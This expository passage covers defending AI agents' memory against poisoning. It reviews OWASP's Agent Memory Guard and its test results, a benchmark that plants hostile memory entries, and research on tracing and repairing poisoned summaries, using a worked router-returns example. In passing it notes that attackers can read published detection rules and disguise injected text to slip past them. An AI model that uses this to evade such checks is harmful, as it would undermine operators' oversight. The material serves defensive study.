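A log is of little use if nobody notices a problem. OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard* is free software that sits between an agent and its memory and checks every read and write. It stores hashes of values that should never change, such as a user's identity, and raises an alert if a value no longer matches its hash. It also looks for typical prompt-injection phrases, passwords and personal data, changes to protected settings, unusually large entries and rapid changes. A policy file determines whether the software allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks what it finds. Operators can also save snapshots of the memory and restore them later.

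Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that, in the project's own test, the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5%) and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. It missed two access keys slightly longer than the pattern it looked for, and one large entry just under its size limit. With only 15 harmless samples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%. The project's creator calls the current detectors "a first layer", partly because attackers can read the published rules and disguise their text accordingly.

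Agent Memory Guard did much worse on plausible falsehoods. *memorywire* presents a benchmark that plants 30 hostile entries in a memory and scores attempts to clean it up. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much poison a method removes, how much good content it keeps, and whether the poison comes back. Agent Memory Guard's detectors scored 0.036. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven methods. The same person designed the benchmark and the recovery software that deletes by source, so independent tests might show a smaller gap.

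Other detectors have a similar weakness. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the detector that caught the most attacks with obvious signs of manipulation stopped 84.44% of those but only 42.50% of the subtler ones. A note saying that customers have 60 days to return a router contains nothing suspicious. Agent Memory Guard's hash checks would therefore help the router company most, and they suit values that should change only through an approved release, such as the system prompt.

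### One bad note, found after nine days

Suppose an editor approves a solved case that says customers have 60 days to return a router. Nine days later, a support worker notices the mistake. In the meantime an agent has written three summaries, directly or indirectly based on the note:

| Entry | What it drew on | What it says | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note | A customer's claim | Customers have 60 days | Withdraws it permanently |
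| Summary A, on late returns | The note and six other cases | Customers have 60 days | Rebuilds it from the other six cases and the returns article |
| Summary B, advice for support workers | Summary A | Accept returns for up to 60 days | Rebuilds it after summary A |
| Summary C, on common questions | The note and 40 other cases | Customers often ask about late returns | Rebuilds it, with the same conclusion |

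**Identify.** The log shows who proposed and approved the note. The provenance links lead forward from the note to summaries A and C, and from A to B, which never cited the note directly. The company also searches for rewordings of the 60-day claim, in case an agent saved it without recording the source. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a rollback can be complete only for the descendants that someone has discovered.

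**Quarantine.** The company withdraws all four entries from search before it repairs any of them, and clears the cache of recent answers. It keeps copies where investigators can read them but the assistant cannot. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) use the same order in *MEMOREPAIR*. They found that six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries available after someone deleted, corrected or replaced a source. Withdrawing all affected entries first reduces that share to zero by design, provided the provenance links are complete.

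The company could restore the whole collection to its state of nine days ago, but if editors approve 20 solved cases a day, removing one bad entry would also remove 179 good ones. *MemSecBench* (2026) suggests that such losses are common. Clean-up after successful attacks removed the poison and kept the good memories only 56.1% of the time, and more of the failures came from damage to good memories than from leftover poison.

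It is better to rebuild the three summaries from their remaining sources, starting with A because B depends on it. An editor checks each summary before it returns to the search index. But when Zhao and colleagues tried to repair every candidate, only 5.5% to 48.8% returned to service, depending on the dataset and the kind of change. The rest failed or needed a source that was no longer available.

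Summary C didn't strictly need rebuilding, because its conclusion was right without the note. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that only about a quarter of the entries derived from a corrected fact were wrong. But leaving those entries in place made the models less accurate. In tests where the original fact had been corrected but an outdated conclusion remained, the models answered 90.7% of questions correctly, compared with 99.6% after the conclusion was removed.

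They also found that a system can safely omit some provenance links. When a model recorded only the sources it thought supported each conclusion, the links led to about half of all descendants in the longest chains but to at least 95% of the wrong ones. The same number of links chosen at random led to only about two-thirds of the wrong ones. These tests used simple yes-or-no facts with fixed rules, and real summaries are less tidy. Omitting links is also unsuitable for content that people are no longer allowed to read. If a customer withdraws permission to use her case, the company has to rebuild summary C even though its conclusion is correct, because the text may still contain her details.

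**Rechecking affected answers.** At 20 questions a day about returns, the assistant has answered 180 since the note appeared. Suppose the log shows that at least one of the four entries was in the context for 60 of those answers. Staff check the 60 against the 14-day policy and find 15 that gave the wrong window. Without a log of which entries went into each answer, they would have had to read all 180, plus any answers on other subjects that mentioned returns.

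The answering service also saved a note when each of those 15 cases closed. Anything derived from these notes can repeat the false claim, so the company has to trace and repair that material too. It contacts the 15 customers, and it repeats the search until it finds no more copies.

### What the company cannot undo

Ding and colleagues distinguish between reverting a stored entry, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system. The router company can revert an entry using its logs and old versions. If the assistant has already arranged a return for a customer outside the 14-day window, the company can cancel the collection. If the refund has already gone out, the company can only ask for the money back or accept the loss. To identify such payments at all, it needs a record linking each action to the stored entries it was based on.

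Some effects of a bad write cannot be remedied. If a customer kept her router for 40 days because the assistant told her she had 60, she has missed the real deadline, and correcting the answer will not change that. The company can honour the false promise, but it may never hear from customers who saw a wrong answer on someone else's screen.

Reading is also irreversible. Revoking access stops further reading, but the person or agent has already seen the content and may have copied it elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues removed *MAP-Graph*'s permission filter, its later checks still blocked most forbidden actions, but every attempted unauthorised read succeeded.

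A false answer can also re-enter the store from outside. If a customer quoted the assistant's 60-day promise on the public forum, the ingestion service may collect her post weeks after the cleanup. The company should keep searching for the claim after later ingestion runs and hold any new copies for review.
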